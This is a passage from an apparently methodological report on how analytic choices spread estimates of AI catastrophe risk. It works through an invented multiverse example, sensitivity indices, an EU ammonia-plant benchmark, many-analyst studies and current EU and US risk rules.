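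Means have a weakness too, because they can depend on extreme events that nobody can estimate well. Most of the sources Righetti used for the severity of an epidemic imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human panel's distribution is so skewed that its mean lies above the 75th percentile. SaferAI's analysts warn that experts find such extremes hard to judge intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount.

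An upper percentile is more cautious than a median, but its value depends on how the analyst pools the experts' ranges. Righetti takes the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. Suppose three experts give 90% ranges of 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10%. His rule gives 0.1% to 1%, which is the middle expert's range and leaves out the disagreement. Drawing from one expert at a time, as SaferAI does, gives about 0.015% to 6.5% if each distribution is lognormal, so the 95th percentile is 6.5 times higher than under Righetti's rule. In practice, some of Righetti's reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that didn't overlap.

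## Running the combinations and finding what drives the spread

Once the analyst has chosen the options, the rest of a multiverse analysis is mostly arithmetic. She tabulates the options, removes combinations of incompatible ones, and calculates an estimate and an uncertainty range for each remaining specification. Then she sorts and plots the estimates and works out how much of the spread comes from each choice point.

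In an invented example, an analyst puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%. To get this figure she modelled one scenario, reported absolute risk, treated the steps as independent and took the median of the experts' answers.

### Tabulating the options

| Choice point | Options, with the factor by which each multiplies the estimate |
|---|---|
| Scenario set | One scenario (1), three scenarios (3) |
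| Baseline | None, i.e. absolute risk (1), a world without AI (0.85), models already on the market (0.1) |
| Dependence | Independent steps (1), steps that share a cause (6.4) |
| Pooling | Median (1), geometric mean (1.04), arithmetic mean (7.6) |

The factors come from the earlier worked examples, which concerned different attacks, so the results don't describe any real AI model. The three baselines are answers to different questions, so the curve will show both a developer's freedom to pick a number and the uncertainty about one risk.

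An analyst may make some choices without noticing, and an exercise in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) could help to find them. The researchers gave AI analysts the written method that one human team had used to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's, but their methods differed on points that the team's report didn't cover. A risk analyst could likewise ask a colleague or an AI system to rebuild her model from its written description, and add a choice point wherever they had to guess.

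### Removing combinations that don't fit together

The options give 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. All can be calculated, but six are worth rechecking because they combine the shared cause with the arithmetic mean.

The factor of 6.4 comes from each expert's doubt about the defenders, and the factor of 7.6 from disagreement between experts. If the experts disagree because some of them expect weak defenders, the arithmetic mean already includes that effect, and multiplying by both factors counts it twice. Removing the six combinations would lower the highest result from 2.9% to 0.46%, and the spread from 3.2 orders of magnitude to 2.4. The example keeps them, on the assumption that each expert is unsure about the defenders but that the experts disagree about something else. In a real analysis, somebody would have to check this assumption against the experts' written reasons.

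Software can apply such exclusions automatically. With Boba (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), the analyst writes the shared code once, marks the places where it varies, and can specify which options are incompatible. Boba then writes a separate script for every valid combination. In one of the paper's examples, the analyst chooses between two data cutoffs and between two types of statistical model, one of which requires a further choice between two distributions. Boba writes six scripts instead of eight, because the further choice doesn't apply to the other type of model. Boba works with any programming language, so an analyst could use it on an existing risk simulation.

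### Calculating the results and catching errors

Each script should save the whole distribution from its Monte Carlo simulation, or at least a central estimate and a 90% range. Otherwise the curve shows 36 dots with no sign of how uncertain each one is.

Before running every specification, it makes sense to check for errors with a few that together include every option. In the 36-specification example, three are enough because no choice point has more than three options. Gu, Jun and Althoff (2023), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*, built this method into an extension of Boba. In seven multiverses, it cut the number of runs needed for a first check by over 98%. The tool also groups similar error messages and lists the options that the failed runs share, which could show, for example, that every failure involves the geometric mean. A small set like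 this can miss errors that occur only when two particular options are combined, though Gu and colleagues consider those rare.

They also warn that a program can run without error messages and still be wrong. This is probably the bigger danger for a risk model. Suppose an expert answers "0.3", meaning 0.3%, and one branch of the program reads it as 30%. The estimates in that branch will be 100 times too high, and on the curve the mistake will look like the effect of an analytic choice.

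Simple checks catch many such mistakes. In the example, the starting specification must reproduce the original 0.02%, and in all 18 pairs the three-scenario result must be exactly three times the one-scenario result. No probability may exceed 1, and no marginal risk in the example may exceed the absolute risk calculated with the same other options.

The analyst also has to report runs that produce no usable result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 specifications of a method for finding which internal connections of a small language model produce a given behaviour. More than half (8,279) found no set of connections that met the required standard. The failure rate was 0.3% under one measure of success and 78% under another, so the measure with the lower rate supplied 52% of the usable results instead of a quarter. A risk multiverse could have a similar problem if one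 expert answers "zero". The geometric mean is then zero, which has no logarithm, and a program that silently drops those specifications would remove some of the lowest results from the curve.

### The 36 results in order

The lowest result is 0.02% × 0.1 = 0.002%, or 2 in 100,000. The highest is 0.02% × 3 × 6.4 × 7.6 = 2.9%, which is 1,459 times (3.2 orders of magnitude) as high. In place of a specification curve, the table below sorts the results into thirds and counts how often four of the options appear in each third, as the curve's lower panel would show.

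| | Lowest 12 | Middle 12 | Highest 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 0.002% to 0.038% | 0.040% to 0.13% | 0.15% to 2.9% |
| Baseline of models on the market | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Shared cause | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Three scenarios | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The seven lowest results all come from comparing the new model with those already on the market, and the five highest all come from using the arithmetic mean. The median of the 36 results is about 0.08%, four times the analyst's original figure.

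It helps to report where the preferred estimate falls among the results. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that its main estimate is at the 62nd percentile of a curve of 200 specifications. In the invented example, the original 0.02% is tenth from the bottom, so 26 of the 36 results are higher. A developer that published only the 0.02% could defend each of its four choices, but readers wouldn't know that most of the alternatives give higher estimates.

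### Dividing the spread among the choices

Every result in the example is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

**log(result) = log(0.0002) + log(scenario factor) + log(baseline factor) + log(dependence factor) + log(pooling factor)**

Each option appears equally often with every combination of options at the other choice points, so the variance of the logarithms (their average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of four variances, one for each choice point. For the baseline, the base-10 logarithms of 1, 0.85 and 0.1 are 0, −0.07 and −1. Their mean is −0.36, and their variance is 0.208.

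| Choice point | Highest factor divided by lowest | Variance of the logarithms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.208 | 35% |
| Pooling | 7.6 | 0.169 | 28% |
| Dependence | 6.4 | 0.162 | 27% |
| Scenario set | 3 | 0.057 | 10% |
| All four | 1,459 | 0.596 | 100% |

No single choice dominates the spread. Even if everyone agreed on the baseline, the remaining 12 results would span a factor of 146, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

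The same method can compare how much the choices and the experts' own uncertainty contribute to the spread. Righetti's reviewers typically gave ranges of about two orders of magnitude for the probability of an epidemic. If every specification had a 90% range that wide and a roughly lognormal distribution, the four choices would account for 62% of the combined variance and the ranges for 38%. A developer that published only one specification with its Monte Carlo range would then omit the variance from the choices, which is the larger share.

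The shares depend on which options the analyst lists. If she adds three more baselines that leave the estimate unchanged, the baseline's share falls from 35% to 26%, behind both pooling and dependence, even though the choice of baseline can still change the result tenfold. The second column of the table doesn't have this weakness, so it should appear beside the shares.

The ranking of choices also depends on the scale. With plain percentages instead of logarithms, the few highest results dominate the variance. Pooling then ranks first with 23% of it, the baseline drops to 9%, and 49% comes from combinations of choices. Logarithms are better here because the question is how many orders of magnitude the results span, but plain percentages would make sense for finding which choices add the most expected deaths.

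### When the choices interact

The example simplifies the baseline. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new model and the comparison risk, and using a fixed factor of 0.1 means that anything that raises the first raises the second in the same proportion. That is reasonable if the analyst calculates both risks in the same way.

Suppose instead that she takes the comparison risks from someone else's published estimate, at 0.003% per scenario without AI and 0.018% with the models already on the market. Her choices about dependence and pooling then change only the risk with the new model. Subtracting 0.018% removes nine-tenths of that risk when it is 0.02%, but only 2% of it when it is 0.97%, as it is with the shared cause and the arithmetic mean.

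The lowest and highest results are the same as before, so the spread is still 3.2 orders of magnitude. But the baseline's share of the variance falls from 35% to about 10%, and more than half of that 10% comes from its interaction with the other choices. An analyst who used the multiplicative table would focus on the baseline, even though dependence and pooling matter far more.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, offer a method called DECIDE for cases like this. It gives each choice point two scores:

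- **The total effect.** Take specifications that differ only in this choice, measure the variance among them, and average over all such groups.
- **The main effect.** Average the results for each option over all the other choices, then measure the variance among those averages.

If the estimate is a pure product of its inputs, the two scores are equal on a logarithmic scale. If the total effect is larger, the choice also affects the estimate through interactions with other choices. On a full grid of combinations, these scores match the *Sobol' indices*, a standard tool for finding which inputs drive the uncertainty in a model's output.

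As a shortcut, many analysts fit a linear regression that predicts the result from the options. Rewolinski and colleagues use a small constructed example to show how this goes wrong. Changing either of two interacting choices always moves the result by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other choice, and changing a third always moves it by 4. In the regression, the first two choices have an estimated effect of zero because their ups and downs cancel.

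In the hurricane multiverse, whether the analyst takes the logarithm of storm damage ranks third of seven choices by total effect, but its main effect is only 0.1% of that total. The regression ranks this choice last and explains only about half of the variation in the results.

Averages can also hide a choice that has a large effect on only a few specifications. Rewolinski and colleagues built a multiverse of 4,096 specifications from 12 choices, one of which affects only 32 specifications, but severely. That choice ranks last by variance averaged over all groups and first by the largest change it can make anywhere. For catastrophe estimates, an analyst should probably report both rankings.

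Even the best ranking of which choices drive the spread applies to only one outcome. In Mahale's study, the choice of success measure had the largest effect on which explanation came out, but it accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in how many connections the explanation included (on a logarithmic scale). The interaction of two other choices accounted for nearly 79% of that variance. Likewise, a ranking of the choices that most affect the estimated probability of an epidemic may be wrong for expected deaths.

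*sensobol* (2021), which presents software for calculating Sobol' indices, mentions their "destructive honesty" as one reason modellers avoid this kind of sensitivity analysis. It may uncover so much uncertainty that the model is nearly useless for policy. A company that needs a low risk estimate has an even stronger reason to avoid it.

### Too many combinations to run or to read

Ten choice points with four options each give over a million specifications, and running 10,000 Monte Carlo draws for each would take more than 10 billion draws. Options that only multiply the result don't need new simulations, because the analyst can multiply the draws from a single run. She can then run a sample of the combinations of the remaining options.

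Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested three sampling methods on five artificial multiverses and a real one with 2,977 specifications. The first picks specifications at random. The second, "round robin", takes each option in turn and picks a random specification that contains it, so that rare options appear early. The third favours specifications that would most influence a linear regression. On average, a sample of about 20% was enough to rank the influential choices correctly. On the real multiverse, round robin needed 9.7% and simple random sampling 16.2%. But round robin over-represents rare options, so the analyst has to reweight the results before averaging them, and in one artificial test it made the choice containing a rare option look more important than it was. The paper's software displays each choice's score with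 a confidence interval as the sample grows, and the analyst can stop once the intervals for the main choices no longer overlap.

Sampling is much worse at finding the ends of the curve. A random 20% of the specifications has a 20% chance of including the highest result and about a 4% chance of including both the highest and the lowest. In a purely multiplicative model this doesn't matter, because the analyst can find both ends by picking the highest or lowest option at every choice point. If the choices interact, she has to search for the ends, for instance by starting from the highest result in the sample and changing one choice at a time.

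A very large multiverse may also be a sign that the analyst included options too freely, a problem that faster computing doesn't solve. The political science analyses that Auspurg criticised, for example, had 3.6 billion specifications.

A specification curve becomes unreadable long before it becomes hard to compute. The published hurricane curve shows only 250 of its 1,728 specifications. *IPMAN*, a paper from November 2026, proposes drawing a decision tree instead. The procedure splits the results by the option that best separates high from low, then splits each group the same way until every branch holds one specification. It then prunes the branches that explain little, for example by keeping just enough of them to account for 90% of the variance. Pruning makes the results faster to read, but it doesn't reduce computing time because every specification has to be run first.

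For a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, the pruned tree has ten groups. Only one has consistently negative estimates, and a reader can trace it back through the branches to the four choices that produce it.

The same rule, applied to the logarithms of the 36 invented results, divides them first by whether the baseline is the models on the market, then by whether pooling uses the arithmetic mean, then by dependence. The resulting eight groups account for 90.3% of the variance, so the pruning removes the scenario set, and the tree doesn't show that adding two scenarios triples the risk. A 90% cutoff seems too low for a risk estimate that somebody will compare with a limit. *IPMAN* acknowledges that the cutoff is a value judgement and recommends registering it in advance or admitting that the analyst chose it after seeing the results. It also recommends publishing the full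 list of choices alongside the tree.

A full grid of combinations isn't always available. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral views devised about 6,000 ways to analyse immigration's effect on support for welfare, of which 4,392 survived a review of their methods. Agents that choose freely don't produce groups of specifications that differ in only one choice, so DECIDE's comparisons are hard to make. The paper instead uses a classifier trained to predict from the choices whether an estimate would be positive. When the grid is incomplete, a fitted model is a reasonable substitute for those comparisons, provided the analyst reports how well it predicts.

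### Attribution inside a single model

SaferAI has already used two attribution methods on its cyber models, but for different questions.

*Shapley values* divide a change among the factors that caused it. The analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their values with AI, one at a time and in every possible order. Each factor's Shapley value is its average contribution across those orders. SaferAI's analysts do this with logarithms. Because their model multiplies the factors together, the order then makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of its value with AI to its baseline value.

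In the invented power-grid example, AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, while the damage per success stays the same, so the risk rises sixfold. On a log scale, attempts account for log 2 / log 6 = 39% of the rise, the chance of success accounts for 61%, and damage accounts for none.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, no factor is the main driver across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest. Some Shapley values are negative, meaning that the factor fell when attackers gained AI. The analysts attribute these partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which also contributed to the two decreases in total risk. The Shapley values therefore partly reflect who answered the questions.

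*Borgonovo indices* measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in total risk. The analyst fixes one factor at a value, measures how far the whole distribution of total risk shifts, and averages that shift over the values the factor could take. SaferAI's four factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) all contribute about equally, which suggests that better data on any one of them wouldn't narrow the estimate much.

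Both methods work within one specification, so, like a Monte Carlo simulation, they don't measure the effect of choices that the specification holds fixed. In SaferAI's models, these choices include the list of scenarios, the leak term of zero, and the assumptions that each step either succeeds or fails outright and that defenders don't respond.

Access to the AI is another such choice. SaferAI's models assume full access, but the analysts say they could add a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Suppose the analyst in the 36-specification example adds this as a fifth choice point, as a simple multiplier of either 1 (safeguards always fail) or an invented 0.1 (they fail one time in ten). The spread grows from 3.2 to 4.2 orders of magnitude. The new choice becomes the largest contributor, with 30% of the variance, and the baseline's share falls to 25%. Rewolinski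 and colleagues note that DECIDE's scores cover only the choices on the analyst's list, so it would have missed this one too.

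## How wide the spread is when independent teams estimate the same risk

The spread of 3.2 orders of magnitude in the invented example depends on its invented factors. Measuring a real spread requires asking several independent teams to estimate the same risk, and nobody appears to have done this for an AI catastrophe. The closest comparison is with chemical plants. Operators of hazardous plants in the European Union must give the authorities a risk analysis, and the European Commission has helped fund exercises in which different analysts assess the same plant.

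### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Seven teams, including Britain's safety regulator, a consultancy and a university, each analysed the same ammonia storage plant. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and equipment for loading and unloading ships and trucks. The plant was real, but its owners wanted anonymity, so the coordinators invented its surroundings and weather.

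The teams first looked for hazards. No two used exactly the same method, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues note in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, but all of them found the most severe accidents. The teams then agreed on 11 accidents that everyone would analyse. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each would require.

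The first estimates of frequency differed by up to four orders of magnitude, partly because the teams had pictured the plant differently. The coordinators therefore standardized details such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated.

The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest. The last column compares estimates of how far the ammonia cloud would spread in calm weather before thinning to a concentration that kills 1% of people in half an hour.

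| Accident | Frequency, first round | Frequency, common assumptions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 | 3 |
| 10-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 20,000 | 6 | 43 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 | 3 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 620 | 19 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 | 154 |
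| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 | 7 |
| Median of all 11 accidents | 150 | 44 | 10 |

The 10-inch pipe shows how much of a spread can come from misunderstanding. In the first round, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use nearly all the time. Once they agreed on these facts, their disagreement shrank from 20,000-fold to sixfold.

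For the truck's loading arm, five of the six teams ended up within a factor of 40 of each other, but the sixth team's estimate was 350 times higher than the next highest. That team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off too early, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flange badly. Data existed only for the first cause, and the team's guesses about the other three made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but if the other teams' data left out trucks that drive away while still connected, those teams' estimates are too low. Whether to add causes that the data may leave out is the same choice as whether to set a leak term to zero, and here it changed the answer more than any other remaining disagreement.

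Lauridsen and colleagues describe the recalculated frequencies as basically within one or two orders of magnitude, apart from the truck's loading arm. That description is a little generous, since the estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differ by more than a factor of 100. For the truck's tank, the gap grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

Other disagreements came from data sources. Teams used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database. Only some teams corrected for corrosion and vibration. Many of these decisions would be easy to miss when listing choice points.

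### From accidents to land-use decisions

The estimates of consequences varied less than those of frequency, though a tenfold difference in distance can mean a hundredfold difference in the area at risk. The teams disagreed most about a ruptured ship's tank. The physics was poorly understood, and estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate instead of dissolving in the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of the dangerous distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams mostly disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed the tank would vanish and release everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one modelled a hole in 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

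The overall risk combines the frequencies and consequences of accidents. For accidents of a severity expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most cautious team. This spread is narrower than the widest spreads for single accidents, probably because a total depends mostly on a few large contributions, and a team that gives a high estimate for one accident may give a low one for another.

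Planners use such results to decide how close to a plant people may live. Under the Dutch rules of the time, the boundary for an existing plant lay where someone who was always outdoors would have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. Five teams whose figures can be compared put this boundary at an average of 125 to 1,310 metres from the plant. The largest zone would cover about 110 times as much land as the smallest. For new plants the limit was 1 in a million, and the estimated distances varied much less, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

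French planners instead based zones on the consequences of severe accidents, whatever their probability. Teams still disagreed under this approach. The zone for a ruptured pressurised tank would extend 570 metres by one team's estimate and 3,800 metres by another's. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the choice of team can matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

The coordinators had placed an unrealistically dense population around the plant. The teams that calculated the risk to this population all agreed that it exceeded the Dutch limit, which allowed accidents affecting ten people at that frequency.

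### Agreement on ranking

The six teams that calculated probabilities got different numbers but ranked the accidents similarly. Four of them ranked an accident at the ship's loading arm as the most likely, and Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six ranked a rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The team that counted failures reached nearly the opposite ranking, because a count of safety barriers ignores how reliable each barrier is. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's loading arm among the least likely.

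So a risk estimate may be a fairly good guide to which danger to tackle first, even when its absolute value is off by a factor of 100. The evidence for this is limited to the top and bottom of a list of 11 accidents, and the teams no longer agreed about the truck's tank after the recalculation, because one team's new figure placed it above several other accidents.

### Other exercises, and the error ranges of single teams

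In *ASSURANCE*, Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) describe an earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990, in which 11 teams analysed a chemical plant and also got very different results. The organisers couldn't trace the sources of the differences in enough detail, so ASSURANCE proceeded in stages.

In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues report on nine partners who studied an imaginary hydrogen filling station. Two teams sorted possible accidents on a coloured grid of likelihood and severity. One put more than 20 in the red zone, while the other put all of its accidents in the green zone, where no further precautions are necessary. The teams had divided the two scales differently, which explains some of this gap. The assumed probability that a hydrogen leak would not ignite also varied, from 0 to 0.85.

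Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, separate from the one with 11 teams, in which the error ranges that single teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. A Monte Carlo range from a single AI risk model probably also understates how much independent teams' estimates would differ.

The ASSURANCE teams visited the plant only once and had to send all later questions through the coordinators, whereas an ordinary analyst can phone the staff. This may have widened the spread in their answers. But the teams also held workshops between the phases and worked from a common list of accidents, which would have narrowed it.

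### Choices that nobody listed

The ASSURANCE coordinators found the causes by comparing the analyses piece by piece. A larger social science study suggests that such comparisons can miss a great deal. Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams had no incentive to find a particular answer, because everyone who finished became a co-author.

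The estimates differed even in direction. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams wrote 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23, and judging it untestable with the data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues then reviewed the teams' 1,261 submitted statistical models and recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. They tried to predict the results from these decisions and from the researchers' expertise and beliefs. About 95% of the variance in results remained unexplained, as did 82% of the variance between teams' average results. More expert teams did not agree more closely, and researchers' prior opinions had no clear link to their results.

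A list of choice points may capture more than a twentieth of the real variation, because much of the share that the regression left unexplained reflects the limits of regression. With results from only 71 teams, a regression can't estimate the effects of 107 decisions, let alone their interactions, and the preferred version used just 18 variables. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models from 23 known decisions. Those decisions presumably produced all the variation in the simulation, yet a regression explained only about 16% of it. Even so, the real teams' results were harder to predict than the simulated ones.

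A multiverse built from one team's list of choices is thus likely to understate the spread between teams, by an unknown amount. If the listed choices account for half of the variance in the logarithms of the estimates, the full spread in orders of magnitude is only √2, or about 1.4, times the spread in the multiverse. If they account for a quarter, the full spread is twice that in the multiverse.

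Social surveys may also be a poor guide to risk models. A risk model multiplies a modest number of explicit factors, so a reader can trace a disagreement to a particular factor more easily than in a statistical model of 31 countries. But an AI risk analyst makes many decisions before assigning a number to any factor, and records few of them.

### AI agents as independent analysts

Studies with many human teams take years. Researchers have recently replaced the humans with AI agents, which makes such studies cheap enough to repeat. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets on the same trading data, at a total cost of $1,558. One hypothesis concerned whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice of measure explained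 95% of the variance between agents. For another hypothesis, the most influential choice explained only 14%, so the share of the spread that comes from easily identified choices varies between hypotheses.

As in the reliability exercise, each analyst's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to how much the estimates differed. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned a range more than three times as wide as the typical agent's standard error.

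All 150 agents also fitted a trend line to the data. None calculated relative changes, the method used by 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Methods also differed between agents built on different companies' models. Of 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 built on Anthropic models. A panel of agents based on one model will therefore tend to show too little disagreement, which is consistent with the narrow spread among SaferAI's simulated experts.

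Written reviews by other agents left the spread almost unchanged. After the agents saw five highly rated reports, estimates that used the same type of measure moved much closer together, but apparently because the agents were copying. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents who had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* reports nearly 5,000 runs on three other questions and shows that somebody could easily steer the result. Agents encouraged to look for supporting evidence endorsed the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to seek confirmation, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. This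 suggests that an instruction to find a low number would distort a developer's risk estimate more than an analyst's own optimism would.

These experiments also test more directly whether a fixed list of choice points can cover the decisions analysts make. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 decisions from AI analysts' work and tried to sort them under such a list. About a third didn't fit, and in at least one case a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

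None of these agents estimated the risk of a catastrophe. A developer or regulator could still ask fifty agents to estimate the same risk from the same expert answers, then compare the models they build. The spread of estimates would probably be too narrow, for the reasons above, but the comparison would reveal modeling choices that the developer's own analysts had overlooked.

### Disagreement among people about AI risk

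For AI, the available evidence concerns people's overall judgements. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a project that brought together forecasters sceptical of AI risk and others concerned about it. Initially, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold gap. After eight weeks of reading and discussion in 2023, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, a gap of about 170-fold.

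The organisers had recruited these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap overstates how much two ordinary panels would differ. The gap also depends heavily on which risk is being estimated. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years.

Estimates within a single group can vary even more. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding zeros, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, a range of three orders of magnitude, while the 15 specialists in existential risk differed by one or two.

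Such extremes are a poor measure of typical disagreement, because the range grows with the number of people. If answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest of six answers are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, and the highest and lowest of 100 are about 5 apart. The medians of the two larger groups were much closer, at 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. For extinction by 2030, however, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters'. That gap is more worrying for risk limits that cover a single year.

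Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement may arise because forecasters mean different things by the same number. He splits a forecast into three parts that add up to one: confidence that the catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. A forecaster who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0. She might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, where the first two parts have the same ratio but she admits to knowing almost nothing. Nobody has shown that this distinction explains the 250-fold gap. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against a simple misunderstanding.

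How a question is asked can affect the estimate more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction from any cause as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by six orders of magnitude, which no real change of opinion explains.

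None of these gaps measures the effect of modelling choices, because the forecasters did not share a model whose parts an analyst could vary. To separate that effect from the effect of who is surveyed, one would give several teams the same expert answers and let them build their own models, then put one model to several panels. A little evidence of this kind exists. Applying different pooling rules to the same 42 survey answers about AI catastrophe produced totals that differed 12-fold. Within one model, results from SaferAI's human and simulated panels could differ by more than a factor of ten.

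### A range for AI catastrophe estimates

If six competent teams estimated the risk of the same AI catastrophe, with the target quantity fixed in advance, the ammonia plant estimates give a starting point for how much different models and data would spread their results. After the teams assessing the plant had agreed on the facts about it, their highest and lowest frequencies typically differed by a factor of 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. The choice of panel adds to this spread, since the tournament's two group medians differed by a factor of 8 for 2100 and 200 for 2030 (0.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude).

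If the two sources are independent, their variances add, so the spreads combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

**√(1.6² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.8 and √(1.6² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.8 orders of magnitude**

This estimate is rough because it treats a gap between two groups like a range across six teams, and it counts some judgement twice, since the ammonia teams also used their own. Two to three orders of magnitude still seems a sensible core estimate, but the true spread could well be wider. AI risk analysts have few incidents and no agreed list of scenarios, whereas the ammonia teams had failure databases and a plant they could walk around. Unrecorded choices would widen the spread further. Teams that borrow the same published model, or use the same language model in place of experts, would agree more closely without being more accurate.

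Independent teams' estimates of the same AI catastrophe risk would therefore probably differ by two to four orders of magnitude, most likely about three. This range is inferred from the figures for the ammonia plant and the forecasters, and extending it to four orders rests on a judgement about how much harder AI risk is to estimate. A spread below two orders would be surprising, because the ammonia teams' final estimates of the people affected differed by that much. If the spread exceeded four orders, the first step would be to check whether the teams had estimated the same thing, since the 20,000-fold disagreement about the 10-inch pipe was mostly about its length and hours of use.

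## Using the spread to check a claim that risk is below a limit

If competent teams would disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by about three orders of magnitude, many plausible risk limits will fall inside their range. One team could then honestly report that a model meets the limit while another reports that it exceeds the limit a hundredfold. A multiverse analysis can show how much a developer's verdict depends on the choices behind its estimate, though it can't settle which team is right. It needs a numerical limit to compare the estimates with, and the main rules for frontier AI don't set one.

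### The limits in force in late 2026

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from a model, and a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough. Developers also write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. For the main risks, these criteria must be tiers based on what the model can do, and developers may add risk estimates.

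The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for problems such as tests that understate the model's ability. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify that finding in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The chapter doesn't set a maximum probability of harm or a size for the margin.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the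 AI Office's first requests for information*.

American state laws give numbers for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to define their own thresholds for such risks and publish their assessments. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports.

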